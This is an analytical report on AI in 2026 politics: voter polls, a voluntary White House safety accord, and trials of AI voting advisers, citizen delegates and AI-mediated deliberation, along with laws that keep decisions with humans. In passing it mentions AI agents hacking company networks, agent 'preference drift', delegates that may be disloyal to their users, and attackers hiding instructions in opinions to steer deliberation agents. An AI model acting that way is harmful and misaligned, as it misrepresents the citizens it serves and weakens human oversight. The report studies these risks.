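On September 29, 2026, five weeks before the election, Trump and executives from Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to safety principles, including working with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended. The accord is voluntary, and Reuters reports that it specifies no consequences for a company that doesn't comply.

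Voters gave Trump a reason to act. In the Associated Press poll, which ended the day before the signing, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. But no published evidence shows that this disapproval produced the accord. AI agents had been hacking into companies' networks, and some of the executives had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Either the hacking or the executives' calls could have led to the same pledge even if voters had been indifferent. Trump also continued to argue that slowing down would help China.

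The accord does not seem to have satisfied the public. The Reuters poll began the day after the signing, and 57% of the voters surveyed still said the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all. Some of them may not have heard about the accord yet.

Voters can get a promise from Washington more easily than a law. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. A spokesman for Leading the Future mentioned the 60-vote threshold after the election. The industry can use these obstacles to block regulation.

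Promises can still have some effect if somebody checks them. After Abbott said that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and the state then shut down the automatic system that issued them. This is the fire-alarm oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described. It worked because permits are public records of decisions about particular buildings.

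### What people respond to

Concern barely rose after 2023, though it should have kept rising if attention followed capability. Incidents have had little visible effect on the broad fear of losing control, but they may have contributed to the general mood.

Many people worry that AI will eliminate jobs, but this worry has not yet led to much action. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that young union members in Michigan were afraid for their careers and that politicians had no robust answers for them. These workers therefore had little to vote for. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation did not differ between occupations, so people do not seem to be responding mainly to the risk to their own jobs.

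Public attention to AI seems to follow harm that people can see near their homes more than improvements in the systems, and electricity bills are only part of that harm. WVXU says the cost of living was central to the campaigns in Ohio, and Reason calls higher electricity prices voters' main concern about data centres. However, when the researchers in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words, only 10% singled out utility costs. Environmental damage came first at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15% and distrust of AI and its industry at 13%.

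Distrust of AI may still make people readier to believe the worst about a data centre. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good were the ones who opposed a data centre nearby. Mamo met voters who felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, though they weren't angry about anything specific AI had done. A politician could turn that feeling into a demand to keep people in charge of government, but in 2026 people expressed it mostly in disputes over zoning.

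### Whether attention has limited delegation

Public attention has had little visible effect on how much governments let AI decide. The data-centre measures restrict buildings, the RAISE Act regulates developers, and the accord covers the companies' own safety checks. None of them stops an official from signing whatever an AI system drafts. Trenton's new charter would let the city council hand its budget to an AI system running in another state.

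Polls about "human control" don't settle what voters would think of an AI system that works exactly as intended and that officials have stopped checking. The eight in ten who want the government to keep AI under human control may not have considered this case. They may be imagining a system that escapes from its makers, as in the *Terminator* film that one respondent mentioned.

The restrictions could slow delegation indirectly by making computing power scarcer and AI more expensive. But drafting a city budget takes very little computing power compared with training a model, so governments would probably be among the last users to stop using AI.

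Opinion and policy moved in opposite directions on military targeting, the one area where the polls asked about a government decision. Transformer reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to supply tools without their standard restrictions on use, and that OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful uses" of ChatGPT while Anthropic was still resisting. OpenAI's agreement loosened the limits on military AI in the same year that opposition to AI targeting grew from 49% to 57%, and nobody could vote on it in a local ballot measure. The report does not show that AI chose any targets.

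## How democratic institutions could adapt, and what trials have shown

Democracies could guard against a transfer of power to AI by using AI to inform citizens and help them deliberate, by letting AI agents act for citizens, or by reserving some decisions for humans by law. Researchers have tested the AI tools, mostly in experiments that didn't make real political decisions. The laws do bind governments, but legislators wrote most of them to protect individuals from unfair treatment, not to keep humans in political control.

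### AI that informs citizens and watches officials

Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist whose lab tested AI voting advice in Japan, wants to build what he calls "political superintelligence". The phrase suggests a machine that governs, but in *Building Political Superintelligence* he uses it for tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions to understand politics and act more effectively. He divides the work into three layers:

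1. Information: AI helps voters and officials to learn what is happening and what each choice would cost.
2. Representation: every citizen has an AI agent that follows politics and acts on her behalf.
3. Governance: binding rules limit what the companies that own the AI can do with it.

The information layer would work much like a good local newspaper. Hall cites research by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that American voters knew more about their candidates where newspapers covered politics more intensively, and that legislators there worked harder. AI could extend that coverage to meetings no reporter attends. Residents could follow local politics with much less effort if it read the agenda of every council and school board meeting, told them which items affect them, and tracked how their representatives vote.

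Current AI systems are not yet reliable enough to advise voters. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's February 2026 election. As a good adviser should, the models responded more to policy views, which moved their recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, than to demographic details, which moved them by 7 points at most. But they still steered left-leaning profiles to the Communist Party, apparently because they couldn't read the major newspapers. Days before the vote, Komine and Hamada (2026) reported in *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* that a growing number of people were using AI to choose a candidate or party.

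A German test had better results. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents and asked which party each should vote for. Most would have voted for a party closer to their views if they had followed the advice. People with little interest in politics or little formal education would have gained the most, and they are probably the voters least likely to study the parties themselves. However, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard formula did, which matches voters to the nearest party on the issues they care about. It hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two parties with left-wing economic policies.

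AI advice favoured a left-wing party in Japan and neglected two in Germany, so a developer couldn't remove the bias by shifting every answer in the same direction. Someone would have to test the advice in each country, and probably before each election.

AI that acts for people can also be swayed by wording. When Hall had AI recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals, its recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse them. In politics, whoever drafts a proposal could exploit this by trying out versions until citizens' AI agents approved one, and an AI drafter could try thousands in an afternoon.

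In another of Hall's tests, agents given repetitive, grinding work became more likely to express Marxist grievances. Hall calls this change "preference drift" and doesn't claim that the agents were conscious or rebelling. The same drift could affect agents that monitor a city council, since that work is mostly repetitive. After reading hundreds of sets of minutes, an agent may no longer judge the next set by the values its user gave it.

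The main objection to AI monitors is that they could miss the mistakes of a government system that runs on the same model. Hall proposes better tests of how AI handles political questions, deals that give models access to good journalism, and tools that detect drift before an agent acts on it. These would improve the monitors, but a city would also need some from a supplier its government doesn't use.

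### AI delegates

An AI delegate would act for its user as well as inform her. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an agent that reads each bill and votes on it as that citizen would, which would make direct democracy practical in a large country. Each agent would answer to one person, unlike Victor Miller's chatbot, which would have decided for a whole city. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) starts with more limited uses, such as advice on ballot measures, and calls agents that vote by themselves far more speculative.

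The process would go roughly like this:

1. The agent interviews its user, or infers her views from how she has voted before.
2. It writes what it has learned into a memory that she can read and edit.
3. When a bill comes up, it estimates what she would think and how sure it is.
4. If it isn't sure enough, it asks her.
5. It votes, perhaps after looking for a compromise with other people's agents.
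6. It tells her what it did, so that she can correct it.

A mistake at any step can change the vote, and the choice of interview questions alone can do so. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a proposal to ban social media for people under 15. A parent leans towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

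In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested how well language models can predict a person's policy preferences, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained the models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, sex, education and political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

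Someone who votes for a party has to take its whole programme, so Gudiño-Rosero also compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They could also predict choices between two policies of the same candidate, with 65% to 77% accuracy, which the rule can't do.

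Even so, an agent that is right 77% of the time would cast almost one vote in four against its user's wishes. An agent in real use might do better, since these models were small by today's standards and were given only a few facts about the people whose choices they predicted. An agent that had interviewed its user should be more accurate, at least on the issues they had discussed.

Mistakes that fall unevenly across political groups could do more damage than frequent ones. All the models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than conservatives' or centrists'. Suppose an electorate is split evenly over a bill, with every liberal in favour and every conservative against. If agents vote correctly for 80% of the liberals and 70% of the conservatives, the bill gets 40% of all votes from the liberals' agents and 15% from agents that misjudged conservatives. It passes by 55% to 45%, although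 the voters were tied.

The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with everyone, and adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75%. This result supports using AI to supplement opinion polls more than it supports letting AI vote.

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried out most of the other steps on a public website where people's agents debate one another. When they wrote, the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations. Each agent interviews its user, then periodically checks for debates and joins those where it judges that it has enough information. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements. A voting rule combines the rankings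 to choose the winning statement.

Agents that joined debates by themselves gave more similar opinions than agents that had first interviewed their users on the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have practically the same meaning. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same few words. Opinions from agents that users ran on other software were just as similar.

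This evidence is indirect, since some users may really have agreed with one another, and only 33 of the opinions came from an interview on the topic. But Low and colleagues suspect that the models' default views were overriding the information the agents had about their users. If so, the votes of a million delegates might reflect only a handful of opinions.

The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges rated them from 1 to 5 on how easily somebody could act on them, where 4 meant a commitment ready to carry out, and the averages were 2.2 and 1.5. Statements that named who should do what scored higher, but fewer agents recognised their users' views in them, at least according to one of the judges.

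Users could edit anything their agents had done, and the website emailed them each week about an action that might misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 revised one. Some of the others were presumably satisfied. Others may not have cared, because the debates decided nothing. The Cooperative AI Foundation post argues that people won't come back to check unless the outcome matters. Checking is also more work for the people who rely on their agents most. Correcting an agent changes only what it does next, so users have to find and fix its earlier contributions themselves.

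Users also don't own their agents, and Hall points out that the company behind a model can change how an agent behaves at any time. A citizen who told her agent to file a complaint against that company would have to trust the agent to do its best. Hall suggests a legal duty of loyalty like a trustee's, and technology that makes breaches detectable. Lavi puts some hope in open-source models, which people could run without relying on a large company. Many people would probably still use whichever agent came with their phone.

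The main objection to delegates is that citizens would get out of practice at politics. AI Frontiers warns that people would lose something if their agents did the arguing and only reported the result to them. People might also start to accept their agent's version of their views as their own. Such a citizen could still dismiss her agent, but she would have little basis for deciding when to do so.

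### AI-assisted deliberation

AI can also help people argue with one another instead of doing it for them. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question. The machine drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the one with the best predicted support. Members criticise it and the machine revises it. In tests with several thousand people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. One machine can also mediate for thousands of groups at once.

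Some disagreements remain after any discussion, so a democracy depends on the losers accepting the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. Fulay tested whether AI could strengthen it among 181 Americans, who voted on a $30 minimum wage, on using race and gender in hiring, and on hiring Americans before foreigners. Some first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart of other participants and could listen to them describe their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

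The chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, which are large effects. It raised people's willingness to abide by the decision by only 0.34, and that result could more easily be due to chance. The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on trust. People became more willing to accept defeat, though their support for the policies didn't measurably change.

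The chart raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview. Fulay suggests that they felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively to losing. A government that interviewed citizens about their opinions for 45 minutes and then decided against them might get the same reaction.

The researchers also invented the majorities in this experiment by choosing which participants each person saw, so that the crowd appeared to disagree with her. This was a sensible way to make sure everyone lost, but it means the chart increased trust in a result nobody had voted for. A government could do the same deliberately, so citizens would need an independent auditor to compare the display with the real votes.

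Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, combined deliberation with delegates. They had 746 Americans help to divide AI safety budgets among four priorities in three different ways, and participants rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10:

| How people took part | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| They joined a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
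| An AI agent interviewed them and spoke for them in the discussion | 6.9 |
| A single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants thought sending an agent was about as fair as taking part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the scale in the table, agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Participants divided evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, though nobody in the study talked to another human.

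Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented invented people. An agent got a budget closer to what its person wanted if that person had told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Speaking later also helped, as did running on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of four rival models. Giving everyone one agent therefore wouldn't give everyone equal influence. A resident who knew these tactics, or could pay for a better model, would get more of what she wanted. An attacker could also hide instructions to the AI in what looks like an ordinary opinion. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks, which can amplify one view or suppress others.

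The main objection to AI-assisted deliberation is that a summary can lose minority views without anyone noticing. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which are about its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might put these under a general category such as "community impact" or drop them. Few people could find the mistake, because they would have to read all the comments, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary. Weinberg wants governments to show participants how the AI classified their comments, and to reject tools that preserve rare opinions less well than human summarisers do. But few public bodies have the staff to test the tools. They depend on private suppliers and, according to Weinberg, routinely give up their right to audit the software or use that right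 badly.

These problems have to be weighed against what happens without AI. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. Weinberg doubts that a city government could have done this before AI. If that is right, officials would otherwise have skimmed most of the responses or never asked for them.

### Rules that reserve decisions for people

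A law can reserve a decision for humans however good AI becomes. Albania's constitution keeps AI out of public office, and laws passed in Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 deny it legal personhood. German federal election law forbids anyone to vote on another person's behalf, so Lavi's agents could not take part in a German federal election. Britain allows proxy votes, but the proxy must be a person who is entitled to vote. These laws are easy to enforce because an AI minister would be hard to hide, but they don't stop a human minister from signing decisions that an AI has made.

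The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to addressing that problem. Since 2018 it has barred organisations, with some exceptions, from making decisions that seriously affect a person by automated means alone. A German case tested whether this covers decisions that a human appears to make. The credit agency SCHUFA calculated scores that lenders used in deciding whether to grant loans. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling applies to credit, but its reasoning is close to a legal test for de facto transfer.

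But the GDPR rule covers only decisions about individuals. A family could invoke it if an algorithm stopped their benefits, whereas residents couldn't invoke it against an AI-written budget. A Canadian federal directive requires a human to make the final decision when an automated system could seriously affect people, but it too covers administration and not lawmaking.

A human decision is weak protection if the human has no real chance to disagree. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. For example, the Dutch tax officials checked families without knowing why the risk model had flagged them. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, but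 those duties don't apply yet, and the act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include software that drafts budgets.

Election law has better models, because people have long worried about machines that count votes. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against the voting computers some districts had used in 2005, holding that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. Colorado kept its machines, but since 2017 officials have compared random samples of paper ballots with the machines' records. If a sample casts doubt on the result, they examine more ballots and, if necessary, count them all by hand.

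A city could test its ability to override budget software in a similar way. Each year, a few analysts could draft one department's budget without AI, and the council could compare it with the software's version. The council would find some errors and still employ people who could take over from the software. The main objection is cost, because the human draft might well be worse and a council that needed to save money would be tempted to drop the exercise.

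A city council normally has to act to stop using an AI system, but if the system's authority expired every two years, the council would have to act to keep it. Parliament has used expiry dates to control the British army since 1689, and it still has to renew the law behind the armed forces at least every five years. It always does, because the country can't do without them. Renewing an AI system would also become a formality once a city couldn't manage without it, so an expiry date works best where staff can still take over from the system.

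### The objection that these schemes leave out politics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think most plans for AI in democracy start from the wrong idea of democracy. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell describes real democracy as a struggle over power and resources, which at its best stays peaceful and produces some good policies. Many AI schemes instead treat it as a way of finding out what the public thinks. Farrell draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who examined the old idea that an assembly should represent a nation as a map represents land. A map can be accurate, but nobody has authorised it to act or can hold it to account.

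His example is OpenAI's call for experiments in which representative groups would discuss how AI should behave. The groups' conclusions would not bind the company, and Farrell complains that such exercises avoid questions like who decides when to release a model and who gets the money. If the public disliked a group's decision, the group would probably have disbanded before anyone could complain to its members.

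This objection is especially serious for AI delegates. An agent that correctly predicts its user's vote supplies good information, but it doesn't build a coalition or punish a party for breaking a promise. Farrell and Han argue that people work out what they want as members of groups such as unions, churches and parties. They also argue that losers keep accepting election results because they have a reasonable chance of winning later. A system that collected each person's preferences separately could weaken the groups that give losers that chance.

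The Cooperative AI Foundation post has a partial reply. Its aim is to include people who are now left out of decisions because consulting them costs too much, not to replace anyone who already takes part. This is reasonable for a tenants' committee that would otherwise hear from five people. It is less convincing for a national government, which could consult a million agents and then ignore the results.

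A better reply is that people who fight over power can use these tools too. A firefighters' union in a pay dispute could use AI to search the city's budget for money the council says it doesn't have. Technology can also enter politics through a party that competes for votes like any other. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026) describes one that ran on embracing the future and won eleven seats in the lower house. Farrell and Han would probably accept much of this, since they want more research on how AI affects existing groups. One of their own examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors, patients and donors' families argued over its rules for about ten years before reaching a compromise most could accept.

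Hall agrees that intelligence can't settle conflicts of values. He also expects AI companies to give up power only under pressure from governments, competitors or an organised public, and thinks none of these is strong enough yet.

### Which transfers each adaptation could prevent

No trial has measured whether any of these adaptations prevents a transfer of power, so the table relies on how each one works:

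| Adaptation | Against a formal transfer | Against a de facto transfer |
|---|---|---|
| AI that informs and monitors | Some help, by explaining what a proposal would do | Useful if it is independent of the system it checks |
| AI delegates | None, and a law letting them vote would itself be a formal transfer | Could make it worse if users don't check them |
| AI-assisted deliberation | Some help, by letting citizens debate a proposal first | Little, unless citizens can see how officials use AI |
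| Bars on office and personhood | Strong | None |
| Right to a human decision | Strong for decisions about individuals | Partial, and only where the human can disagree |
| Expiry dates | Strong, because legislators must act to renew the authority | Weak once the government depends on the system |
| Tested overrides | Little | Strong, because staff can still take over |

Legislators have more reason to ban formal transfers of power to AI than to maintain tested overrides, which use up some of the savings the government bought the software to get. Idaho and Utah denied personhood to AI before any AI system had a serious chance of holding office, and doing so cost them almost nothing. A council could ban AI mayors in one evening, but to keep the ability to override its budget software, it would have to pay analysts every year, including the years in which the software made no mistakes.
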